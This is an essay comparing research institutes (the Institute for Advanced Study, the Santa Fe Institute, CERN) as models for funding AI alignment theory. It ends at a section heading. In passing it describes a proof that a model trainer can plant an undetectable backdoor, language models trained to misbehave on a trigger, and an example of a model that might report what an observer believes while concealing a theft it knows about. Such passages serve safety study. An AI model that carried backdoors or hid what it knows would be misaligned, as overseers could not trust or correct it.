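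Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Fuld funded the Institute after selling their Newark department store to Macy's in September 1929. According to Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*, they had about $30 million to give away and wanted to found a medical school. Flexner told their advisers that Newark had neither a university nor a suitable hospital for one. He then asked them, "Have you ever dreamed a dream?" and gave them a chapter from his book on universities. He had spent years trying to turn Johns Hopkins into a university without undergraduates, but the plan had stalled for lack of money.

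The Institute had a few permanent professors and more visiting members, who typically stayed for a year. It gave no degrees. Flexner promised one recruit "no duties—only opportunities," as Public Discourse (2017) reports. By 1957 there were about 75 members in mathematics, which then included physics, and 25 in history, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute* (1957).

The Institute did not think this arrangement suited every subject. The Crimson quotes a report describing mathematics as "self-contained, self-sustaining, and almost self-generative," so that a small group could keep up with the whole field by talking to one another. Economics and politics were much less self-contained. The Institute had little capacity for statistical work and was remote from current affairs, and in 1949 it merged its economics and politics school into a new school of historical studies. Anyone who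 wants to copy the Institute for alignment research would need to decide whether alignment theory is more like mathematics or economics.

### What came of it

Some of the best work at the Institute was the kind Flexner had hoped for. In 1938 Kurt Gödel lectured there on his proof that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. John von Neumann wrote the founding book of game theory with Oskar Morgenstern, an economist at Princeton University. In 1956 the physicist Chen Ning Yang, a professor at the Institute, and Tsung-Dao Lee of Columbia University proposed that one of the basic forces might lack symmetry between left and right. Chien-Shiung Wu, an experimenter at Columbia, showed within months that it does, and Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize in 1957.

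Einstein spent most of his Princeton years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. He paid little attention to the nuclear forces, which physicists were discovering at the time and which a unified theory would now have to include. Wu's experiment quickly answered Lee and Yang's question, but no experiment could show Einstein that he was looking in the wrong place.

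### Von Neumann's computer

In June 1945 von Neumann, who had advised Los Alamos on implosion, told the mathematics faculty that the Institute could lead a computing project. Dyson writes in *An Artificially Created Universe* that mathematicians who had done applied work during the war were expected to leave it behind, and that the project would triple their school's budget. The humanists didn't want the engineers either. "Mathematicians in our wing? Over my dead body! And yours?" one of them cabled the director, Frank Aydelotte. But Aydelotte was desperate to keep von Neumann, so he backed him.

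Von Neumann asked for about $100,000 a year for three years. He argued that government laboratories built machines for narrow purposes and that a company would be stuck in its own routines, so only a purely scientific organization could make a fresh start. Most of the money came from the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*. The Institute supplied housing, staff and some funds. About a dozen young engineers finished the machine in under five years for less than $1 million.

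The Institute's computer had a memory of 1,024 "words" of 40 binary digits each, about five kilobytes. Instructions and data shared this memory, so a user could change the machine's task by loading different numbers into it. Von Neumann's group circulated its design reports widely, and by March 1953 other laboratories had completed eight copies. The original machine did calculations for the hydrogen bomb. A meteorology group under Jule Charney used it for some of the first computer weather forecasts, and a biologist named Nils Barricelli used it to try to make strings of numbers evolve.

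Von Neumann left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in February 1957. That summer the Institute handed the machine to Princeton University. The Crimson explained that the problem had stopped being "advanced." Building such a computer had required someone of von Neumann's brilliance in 1946, but after 1952 companies were improving on it, and the Institute saw no point in running an aging machine as a laboratory instrument. Freeman Dyson, a physics professor at the Institute, later said instead that the snobs had taken their revenge.

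Both explanations are probably partly true. The machine still worked, and the university used it until about 1960, but IBM was already selling faster computers. A student who managed its night operators in 1957–58 told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he also used it for his senior thesis. The account that makes the Institute look worst comes largely from Freeman Dyson and his son George, a historian. Physics World's *Von Neumann's computer* (2012) calls George's book "fascinating but flawed."

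Dijkgraaf, a later director of the Institute, credits Flexner with unintentionally making the digital revolution possible. This is generous to Flexner's theory, because von Neumann knew what he wanted to build and his sponsors knew what they wanted to calculate. The Institute did give von Neumann a secure post while he pursued an unpopular plan, and it had no product line for the plan to threaten. Xerox's researchers would probably have benefited from a similar arrangement. But the Institute was a poor place for the project to grow, because engineers had no natural career there and the project depended on one professor. An alignment institute modeled on Flexner's could face the same trouble if one of its theorists produced something that needed engineers to maintain it.

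### Feynman and Hamming

Richard Feynman, who was a graduate student at Princeton around 1940, thought the Institute was bad for the people it was meant to help. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he pitied the great minds sitting in a lovely house by the woods with no classes to teach. When they had no ideas, he wrote, they had no students asking questions and no experimenters to talk to, so they felt guilty and still had no ideas. He turned down a position there.

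In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research," the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming said that the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, judging by their work before and after they arrived. He blamed fame. He thought that celebrated scientists felt obliged to work only on great problems and stopped working on the small ones, which he called "acorns," that grow into great work. People often cite his remark alongside Feynman's complaint, which was not about fame.

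Hamming's before-and-after comparison is unfair to the Institute. It hired people who had just done superb work, and most such people will do something less superb next, wherever they are. Einstein had begun looking for his unified theory in Berlin, surrounded by colleagues. The early professors were also less isolated than Feynman implied. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton* notes that they shared a building with the university's mathematicians. The Institute's professors moved to their own building in 1939, the year Feynman arrived at Princeton.

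Feynman's own career complicates his argument, because it also supports Flexner's case for research with no practical aim. He recalled that he was burned out at Cornell after the war and decided to do physics only for fun. He saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria, worked out the relation between its wobble and its spin for no particular reason, and found that this led him back to the problems that won him a Nobel Prize. Like Flexner, Feynman wanted freedom from having to be useful, but he also wanted people around who would interrupt him.

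### Two studies of research freedom

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding biologists, and it offers better evidence than either man's recollections. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time while they keep their university laboratories. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose the appointment get money to wind down their work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects on shorter cycles, and scientists who fail to deliver may not have their grants renewed.

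The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison implied, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published about 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. This suggests that they took bigger risks, since HHMI's choice of better scientists could explain the additional highly cited papers but would hardly explain the additional poorly cited ones.

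HHMI's selectors may still have spotted promise that publication records don't show. Its scientists also got more money and prestige, and the study can't separate their effects from that of the longer horizon. Azoulay stressed the horizon, telling MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to at most four mathematicians under about 40 every four years, with contenders who had won other major prizes but not this one. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, and then the medalists fell behind. Borjas and Doran traced about half of the decline to medalists trying unfamiliar topics, which take time to learn. The medal carries very little money, so its effect must come mostly from reputation and the demands and opportunities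 that follow.

One group did better with more freedom and the other did worse, but the two studies made different comparisons. Azoulay and colleagues compared freer scientists with more constrained ones. Borjas and Doran compared medalists with contenders who already had secure jobs at good universities, so they were measuring the effect of great fame on people who were free anyway. HHMI also kept reviewing its scientists, while Fields medalists face no such review. Finally, a biologist with a big laboratory can explore a new field while a dozen assistants keep producing papers, but a mathematician who changes subject usually has to stop and learn it.

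In both studies, people who felt secure explored more. Whether that was good for mathematics depends on what they found, which falling publication rates don't show. Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal in 2002, the year he became a professor at the Institute, and gradually left the field in which he had won it. A count of his papers would suggest a decline, but he had discovered errors in his own published proofs that other mathematicians had missed, and he spent years developing foundations that would let computers check such work. The Institute brought together dozens of visitors for a year on the subject in 2012–13.

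The Institute's permanent professors are in much the same position as the medalists, but an alignment funder could copy HHMI fairly easily. The funder would offer long terms, tolerate early failure, hold a serious review after five years, and let researchers stay close to students and colleagues.

### Alignment theory without feedback

MIRI is the closest thing alignment has had to a small Institute for Advanced Study. Its donors let its researchers spend years on questions the researchers considered fundamental, without having to teach or develop a product.

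Its best-known theorem shows what that could achieve. In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. They treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market. They defined a good reasoner as one whose prices no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. They proved that an algorithm meeting this standard exists and learns to predict many patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them.

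The theorem is correct and many readers thought it beautiful, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. Companies went on to build AI models that learned from huge amounts of text and looked nothing like the algorithm. MIRI's later research, most of which it kept private, was less successful, as Soares conceded in 2020.

Flexner's defenders could say that it was too soon to judge. About thirty years passed between Maxwell's equations and Marconi's radio, and AI agents that pursue a goal for hours look more like the idealized agents in MIRI's theory than the chatbots of 2022 did. But a theory can guide the builders of superintelligence only if it is ready before they finish. MIRI's mathematicians, like anyone at the Institute, could tell whether a theorem followed from its assumptions. They had no equivalent of Wu's experiment to show whether they had chosen the right assumptions, and in this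 respect alignment theory is more like economics than mathematics.

Theorists can create some feedback for themselves. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, worked on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI model guards a diamond and knows that a thief has tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train the model to report the theft rather than what a person watching the screen would believe. One researcher proposed a training method, and another described a situation in which it would fail. They repeated this until the method broke or nobody could break it. In 2022 the center awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions for proposals, none of which solved the problem. This process could rule out a bad idea in an afternoon, but it could also rule out an idea that would have worked in practice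 and failed only in a far-fetched case.

### Definitions in the manner of cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that hopes to do for AI safety what theorists did for cryptography. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They point out that people kept breaking and patching early codes until researchers worked out what "secure" should mean.

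Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one of those definitions in 1982. It is usually stated as a game in which an attacker picks two messages, a defender flips a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and the attacker guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + ε(n), where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than one over any power of n. The definition ruled out any public-key scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way, including the basic version of RSA, because the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare the results with the defender's ciphertext.

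The same approach has already produced a result about AI models. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by querying the model. A safety team therefore could not certify a model from a dishonest supplier by testing it for hidden behavior. The proof covers deliberate sabotage and does not show whether misbehavior that arises in ordinary training would be as hard to find.

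The game is much harder to write for "honest" or "harmless" because a referee has no coin flip to check. Cryptographers also had to revise their definitions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decode web traffic by sending altered messages to a server and watching its error replies. Theorists had published a stronger definition covering such attacks years earlier, but engineers widely adopted it only after his attack. Definitions also don't protect anyone when a scheme's mathematics turns out to be weak, as Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 about some of the cryptography in use. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that people may not get a second try with a superintelligent system.

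Like Flexner's Institute, RESI will have visitors and share ideas early, but its working groups, on topics such as how to verify work delegated to an AI system, will all pursue one mission. It plans to test its constructions in real systems and relies on visitors to keep it in touch with AI companies. Feynman thought the Institute lacked this kind of contact with practical work. RESI's answer to whether its approach is fast enough begins, "It has to be." In cryptography, sixteen years passed between Goldwasser and Micali's definition and Bleichenbacher's attack. RESI has not yet produced results of its own.

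Carnegie Mellon University's center for conceptual research, CoRe Safe AI, keeps closer to current systems. It describes early theoretical work on AI safety as reasoning from abstract ideas such as agents and intelligence explosions, and welcomes the experiments that chatbots have since made possible. But it worries that researchers who study only today's systems will miss future problems, so it wants theory that takes account of each new generation of AI models. This is a sensible response to MIRI's experience, though theorists who revise their ideas with every release may have trouble anticipating the next one.

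### When AI systems can prove the theorems

Flexner gave his professors time to think, and the mathematicians spent much of it finding proofs. AI systems now prove theorems that specialists had been unable to prove for decades. RESI intends to use AI agents throughout its research, including to look for flaws in its definitions and to write and check its proofs.

This should help most with definitions that have detectable errors. For example, a theorist might define an honest system as one that never asserts anything it believes to be false. An agent might notice within minutes that a system that says nothing would qualify, as would one that misleads people with carefully chosen truths. In the past, a group might have built on the definition for a year before someone pointed this out.

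A definition can also be consistent, rich in consequences and irrelevant to any system that people will build. Agents could then prove hundreds of correct theorems about it, giving theorists more reason to believe they were making progress. Correcting that mistake still requires someone who knows how AI models are trained and can point out that the theorems don't describe them. Human theorists will probably do more good by choosing what to define and talking to such people than by proving theorems in isolation.

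They will also cost more to keep. Wikipedia's *Institute for Advanced Study* puts the Institute's endowment at $784.7 million in 2020 and its current faculty at 25. Spending 4 percent of the endowment each year would provide about $31 million. If each professor used as much agent work as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, the bill would be $15 million, nearly half of that. Theorists may need less, but the endowment would have to cover more than salaries and a library.

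Young theorists have the least certain future. Mathematicians have traditionally learned which questions are worth asking by spending years on proofs that agents can now write. RESI promises to protect its junior researchers' credit and careers, but nobody knows yet how people will learn to choose good questions without those years.

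## The Santa Fe Institute and other interdisciplinary institutes

The scientists who planned the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1980s first considered copying the Institute for Advanced Study. The planners, mostly senior people at Los Alamos, thought science had split into specialties whose members had stopped talking to one another. They wanted an institute with no departments, where physicists and economists could work on the same problem. Some alignment researchers want something similar, because biologists and economists have long studied how agents pursue goals, learn and compete.

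### Picking the people first

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, led the group. As a member of President Reagan's science council, he had seen distinguished specialists struggle with questions that crossed fields. His colleagues agreed that they needed a new institute long before they agreed on what it should study. According to *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001), one founder proposed computer science. The particle physicist and Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann thought this too modest and wanted a "grand synthesis" on the scale of plate tectonics.

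In the fall of 1984 the founders held two workshops in Santa Fe, and about 90 percent of the invited scientists came. "We were picking the people, not the topics," Cowan wrote, as quoted in German's *Conception to birth*. The physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls in *My Part in an Origin Story* that when he asked what the point of one discussion was, Cowan in effect asked him what he thought they should do, and he suggested complex systems. Several speakers had described simple parts that together behave in complicated ways nobody could predict from the parts alone. The founders called their subject "complexity" and deliberately left the word vague so that many sciences would fit.

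The Santa Fe Institute's reliance on visitors, which people now admire, was partly the result of a lack of money. The founders had wanted to run a graduate university but never raised enough for one. Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the budget for 1985 was $83,000, and the institute's first telephone was in a founder's bedroom. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation later agreed to give $250,000 a year each, and in 1987 the staff moved into a former convent.

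Dillon visited the Santa Fe Institute in 2001 and found about 15 full-time scientists and more than 100 visitors a year. Nobody had tenure. Groups formed around a question and broke up when their members lost interest or went home. A larger "external faculty" held jobs elsewhere and visited repeatedly. Mark Newman, a physicist who studied fossil extinctions and networks of scientific collaborators, had been there five years and was sorry that his time was almost up. The institute generally did not invite back people who preferred to work behind closed doors.

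Some researchers had good reason to prefer the Santa Fe Institute to a university. The physicist James Crutchfield told Dillon that senior colleagues at Berkeley had urged him to choose between theory and experiment, when he wanted to do both and also run simulations. But Dillon thought the freedom to choose one's own questions suited only some people. University departments largely decide which questions their members study, while a researcher at Santa Fe who could not pick good ones might start many projects and finish few.

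The federal government supplied about half of the Santa Fe Institute's $5 million budget in 1995. By 2012, more than 65 percent of its money came from private sources, according to the Santa Fe Institute (2013). Private funding gave the institute more freedom to choose its subjects but exposed it to the stock market. *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times*, in The Scientist, describes how Geoffrey West, then the president, made what he called a "preemptive strike" on costs when the market fell sharply. His cuts included renegotiating the fees of visiting scientists, on whom the institute depended most.

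### Physicists and economists

The institute's first resident program began because John Reed, the chief executive of Citicorp, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its heavy losses in Latin America. He paid for a ten-day workshop in September 1987. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, invited ten economists, and Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, invited ten natural and computer scientists.

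Most of Arrow's economists assumed that people choose the best option open to them and make no systematic forecasting errors. They then solved for an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market. The physicists thought these assumptions were far too strong. In *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics*, Fontana (2009) repeats Anderson's reported reaction: "And you guys really believe that?" The physicist Norman Packard objected that equations with a fixed list of variables cannot describe an economy where new products keep appearing.

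Economists had heard much of this before but had generally set it aside because nobody could study learning or limited reasoning with the same mathematical rigor. Arrow conceded that some standard equations had several solutions, including chaotic ones, so even a correct theory might not give sharp predictions. But he wanted the new methods to supplement the old theory where it failed. More than twenty years later, he told Fontana that the two sides had "never really cohered."

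Reed still committed $1 million over four years. The program's first director was Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist who wanted a bigger break with standard theory than Arrow did. His best-known example uses El Farol, a bar near the convent. Suppose 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot all make the same correct forecast, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is packed, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes.

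Arthur gave each simulated customer a few rules of thumb, such as "the same number as last week," and each customer followed whichever rule had recently worked best. Attendance averaged about 60, although individual customers kept changing their minds. Economists call this agent-based modeling, in which they simulate many individuals who follow rules instead of solving equations for the whole market. Arthur, the computer scientist John Holland and others then simulated a stock market in which investors tested forecasting rules and discarded the bad ones. The simulated market produced speculative bubbles and long spells of turbulence, as real markets do.

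Three volumes of papers record how the program's ambitions changed. The first, from 1988, mostly presented the two sides' methods. In the second, *Process and Emergence in the Economy* (Arthur, Durlauf and Lane, 1997) described a "Santa Fe perspective" that rivaled standard theory, but admitted that the volume's contributors did not share a single coherent vision. In the third, from 2006, Steven Durlauf and Lawrence Blume wrote that standard theory had absorbed the institute's advances without fundamentally changing.

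Durlauf had signed both introductions. Fontana thinks the change had more to do with who was in charge than with the ideas, since the later directors were closer to Arrow and had more to gain from mainstream acceptance. The program's last director, Samuel Bowles, closed it in 2004 and started one in behavioral sciences.

Economists eventually took up some of the work. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, credit simulations with helping to explain why turbulent days in markets come in clusters, how a large trade moves prices, and how trouble spreads through the financial system. Both have ties to Santa Fe, but their 91-page review appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which mainstream economists read, 38 years after the workshop. Reed had wanted to know why economists missed a particular crisis, but the work led to a better understanding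 of how markets behave in general.

*Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) suggests that economists were slow to adopt agent-based modeling partly because mathematics already required them to say exactly what they meant, as a simulation would. Alignment researchers might gain more from simulations, since they still argue about what their main terms mean.

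### Thirty-one definitions

Jerry Sabloff, then the institute's president, wrote in a 2014 newspaper article that its founders' plan would "revolutionize the worldwide institution of science." Supporters can point to work well outside economics. In 1997 West, then a physicist at Los Alamos, and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist tried to explain why an animal's energy use rises more slowly than its weight. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. They derived this relationship from the geometry of the branching vessels that carry blood. Biologists still dispute both the explanation and the exact ratio, but the claim is clear and can be tested with measurements.

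The science journalist John Horgan was much less impressed. In *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995), he reported that the physicist Seth Lloyd had counted at least 31 definitions of complexity. Under one of them, a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. By that standard, a page typed by monkeys is more complex than a page of *Finnegans Wake*, because random letters have no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

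Horgan's strongest point was that although simple rules can produce complicated patterns on a computer, it doesn't follow that simple rules produced the complicated patterns in the world. Even Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, complained of colleagues who noticed that a simulation looked like something in nature and immediately treated the simulation as an explanation. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called the institute's work on artificial life "basically a fact-free science."

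The institute's researchers disagreed about how to answer the criticism. Arthur blamed journalists for 90 percent of the exaggeration. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist there, said she did not know what a unified theory of complex systems would even mean. Anderson thought some principles were very general but none worked at every level of nature. Ellen Goldberg, who became president that year, later told Dillon that much of the criticism was wrong, but she could see why some scientists' vague answers had frustrated reporters. She pressed for rigor and let researchers write their own grant applications.

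These replies gave up the unified theory, and Horgan thought that without it the institute was just another place where people used computers to study problems in their own fields. That seems too harsh. Biologists make discoveries without an agreed definition of life, and Crutchfield had found it hard to do his work at Berkeley.

The institute's researchers also corrected one another. Packard and Christopher Langton had claimed that simple grid-based programs called cellular automata compute best at the "edge of chaos," between rigid order and randomness. Crutchfield and Mitchell ran their own experiments and did not find this. They could check the claim without settling what "complexity" meant, because it was about a particular kind of program.

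An alignment institute could also work without an agreed definition if its members made claims this specific. However, an AI company has to decide whether a new system is aligned well enough to release, a problem Santa Fe did not have because nobody had to decide by a certain date whether an economy was complex.

### What crossing fields costs

Gell-Mann used to say that a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together would have to ask either the physics or the biology department for money. Much later, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, found evidence for a similar complaint in 18,476 proposals sent to one Australian funding program between 2010 and 2014.

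Bromham and colleagues scored each proposal by how evenly it was spread across the fields its applicants had listed and how far apart those fields were, using a method evolutionary biologists use to measure how closely species are related. A project split equally between economics and zoology would score much higher than one that was nine-tenths economics, or one that combined two branches of economics. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, whatever the year, the main field or the number of fields. The records don't show whether reviewers were unfair to these proposals or whether the proposals were weaker.

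Interdisciplinary researchers who get funding face other problems. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko's *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017) examined almost 900 scientists at research centers and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work drew on more disciplines had more citations but published fewer papers. According to the National Academies, their citations also varied more from paper to paper, so the work was riskier.

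Leahey and colleagues also collected unpublished papers to see whether journals were causing the delay. In a summary of the study, Leahey attributes most of the penalty to an earlier stage, when collaborators plan and carry out the research and have to learn to understand one another. The study can't show that mixing fields caused the difference, because ambitious scientists may be more likely to try it. Papers may also collect citations more easily from two fields than from one. If most of the penalty does come at the start, a funder who judges a mixed team after one year will see it when it is least productive.

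Counting papers may also be the wrong way to judge a center. Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making?*, point out that earlier studies looked mostly at publications and grants, although universities also set up these centers to reach industry and the press. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland compared centers that organized collaboration differently. Researchers at one worked toward concrete products, while those at an environmental center pooled knowledge from several fields to find new ways of framing a problem. The environmental center's approach is closer to what alignment needs if researchers have not yet settled how to formulate the problem.

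### Borrowing from other sciences

Two ideas from other fields have already changed how people train and test AI models. When developers use RLHF, they have to turn a rater's choice between two answers into a numerical score. They usually do it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It is closely related to rules that psychologists use to describe human choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

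e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The other idea comes from biology. Geneticists study fruit flies because they can breed a particular defect into the flies and watch what happens. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues proposed making "model organisms of misalignment," AI systems that researchers train to have a specific fault. The language models they trained to misbehave when given a trigger are an example.

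Engineers and company researchers borrowed both ideas without an interdisciplinary institute. This was easy because a formula or an experimental design can be learned from a few papers. An evolutionary biologist's knowledge of how selection favors cheats is probably much harder to pass on, because most of it is about particular cases and when they make good comparisons.

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is the group that has tried hardest to pass on this sort of knowledge. Nora Ammann, who later helped to run ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, co-founded it. Since 2022 it has run a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and political theory with mentors in AI safety. It advertised the 2026 fellowship as three months in London, with $4,000 a month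 and help with housing.

Its clearest product so far is the former fellows who have gone to AI safety laboratories, the UK's AI Security Institute and universities. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reports that several fellows moved into AI safety, and that one mentor rated a fellow's interpretability paper at about the 70th percentile. The group also wanted a better balance of research directions, which it considered its usual strength. These are the group's own judgments, and it does not say how many fellows would have moved into AI safety anyway. A fellowship in Cape Town has since adopted PIBBSS's methods, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

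Crutchfield spent years at the Santa Fe Institute and at Berkeley working on computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember about a process to predict it as well as possible. In 2024 Adam Shai, a neuroscientist supported by PIBBSS as an affiliate, applied the theory to transformers with Paul Riechers, a physicist who had studied under Crutchfield, and others.

They imagined a hidden machine that moves at random among three states and emits a letter at each step. Someone who sees only the letters can't know which state the machine is in, but can hold a belief about it, such as 60 percent for the first state, 30 for the second and 10 for the third, and revise it after each letter. Each possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the three states. Over many letters the points form a fractal, which can be calculated in advance from the theory.

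Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about the machine. They found the same fractal in its internal activity. The theory had predicted what would be inside a trained network before anyone looked, which is rare in interpretability. But the network was tiny and its data artificial, so the result did not give companies a new way to test or train their AI models. A method based on it would have to work on models whose training data come from no known machine.

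Shai's appointment was longer than a summer fellowship. If most of the difficulty of combining fields arises during planning, as Leahey and colleagues found, three months may be just long enough for a biologist to learn what alignment researchers are arguing about. A funder could treat the summer as a trial and pay the most promising pairs for another two years, with the visitor spending part of that time at a company that trains AI models.

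## CERN and proposals for a shared AI safety facility

After the Second World War, no European country could easily afford a competitive particle accelerator alone, so in 1954 twelve countries founded CERN, near Geneva, to build and run accelerators together. People who call for a "CERN for AI" see a similar problem today, because few universities or governments can pay for the computing power behind the most capable AI models.

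Member states run CERN's laboratory and accelerators under a treaty, while visiting physicists run the experiments under agreements that are not legally binding. Most proposals for a shared AI safety facility include only one of these two layers of governance.

### States run the laboratory

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council, which approves research programs, adopts the budget and appoints the director-general. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and every state has one vote however much it pays.

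CERN members' contributions depend on national income. For 2026 CERN set Germany's share at 20.4 percent and France's at 13.0 percent, or about 160 million Swiss francs. Estonia pays roughly 2 million francs and has the same vote as Germany. Large members can accept equal votes because all members contribute the same thing, money. A facility that depended on AI models from American companies would probably have to offer the United States more than an equal vote, and smaller members might then see less reason to pay.

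To limit interference by member states, CERN's convention also bars staff from taking instructions from any government. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments loses its vote. However, no state has to share information if it thinks doing so would harm its security. This exception rarely affects particle physics, but in AI a government could use it to withhold the findings a shared facility most needed.

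Countries can take part without joining the Council. The United States is not a member, but it contributed $531 million to CERN's largest accelerator and its detectors, and American physicists make up a large share of their users. Politics can still limit participation. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War but ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

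### The experiments run themselves

CERN built and operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its largest accelerator, which smashes protons together in a ring 27 kilometers around. Separate collaborations built most of the detectors that record the collisions. About 3,000 scientists sign the papers of each of the two largest collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, and most of them work for universities and national laboratories in dozens of countries.

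Each collaboration rests on a memorandum of understanding, in which every institute and its funding agency promise to supply particular parts, people or money. Neither collaboration is a legal entity, and the promises cannot be enforced in court. But a university that failed to deliver its part of the detector would let down thousands of colleagues whose goodwill its physicists need for the rest of their careers.

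Each institute has a vote on a collaboration board, which elects a spokesperson to lead the experiment for a few years. The members' home institutes pay their salaries, so the spokesperson can't fire anyone and has to persuade people instead. This works partly because members who want to publish results need the whole detector to function.

CERN approved two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, so that each could check the other. The teams deliberately chose different designs. ATLAS measures the energy of photons (particles of light) with layers of lead in liquid argon, while CMS uses about 75,000 dense crystals, so a fault in the crystals would not affect ATLAS's measurements. The second detector cost roughly another half a billion francs in materials.

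In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration announced a result from a single detector that shows why physicists build more than one. The team had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on their way from CERN to an underground laboratory in Italy. They seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had spent months looking for a mistake before it announced the result. The main cause of the error was a badly connected optical cable, and ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, found that the neutrinos traveled no faster than light.

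### One result, from analysis group to paper

In 1964 theorists proposed a field that gives some particles their mass. If the field existed, a particle later called the Higgs boson had to exist too. By the time the LHC started, physicists could use the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, to predict how often collisions would make a Higgs boson and how it would break apart, but the main thing they still didn't know was its mass.

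Roughly one Higgs boson in 400 decays into two photons. If the photons have energies E₁ and E₂ and fly apart at an angle θ, the mass m of the particle that produced them satisfies

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ),

with mass expressed in units of energy. Two photons of 62.5 billion electronvolts (GeV) flying in exactly opposite directions, for example, give a mass of 125 GeV. Physicists calculated m for every suitable pair and plotted how many pairs they had at each value. Most pairs came from ordinary collisions and formed a smoothly falling curve. A Higgs boson would add a small bump at its own mass.

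A working group in each collaboration searched for this bump while others searched for different decays. People who want to find a bump can adjust their selection of events until one appears. CMS therefore fixed its selection rules before anyone looked at the 2012 data in the region where the Higgs boson might be. Reviewers from elsewhere in the collaboration then questioned the analysis, and every member could comment on the draft paper. ATLAS had a similar process, and the two collaborations kept their results from each other.

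This review can keep false signals from being published. Four ATLAS members wrote an internal note that reported a two-photon signal near 115 GeV, and somebody leaked it on a physics blog in April 2011. The note had not passed review, and the signal disappeared when the collaboration examined more data.

On July 4, 2012, spokespersons Joe Incandela of CMS and Fabiola Gianotti of ATLAS presented their experiments' results at CERN. Both experiments had found an excess of about five standard deviations, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. Without a new particle, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. CMS put the particle's mass at 125.3 GeV and ATLAS at 126.0, which agreed within their margins of error. The collaborations submitted their papers on July 31, and *Physics Letters B* published them together in September. Each paper had nearly 3,000 authors.

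Agreement between two detectors doesn't guarantee that a result is real. In December 2015 both reported a modest excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what it could be, but by the following August the excess had disappeared as more data came in. Neither collaboration had claimed a discovery, because it was well short of the five standard deviations required.

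### Slow papers, blurred credit and one machine

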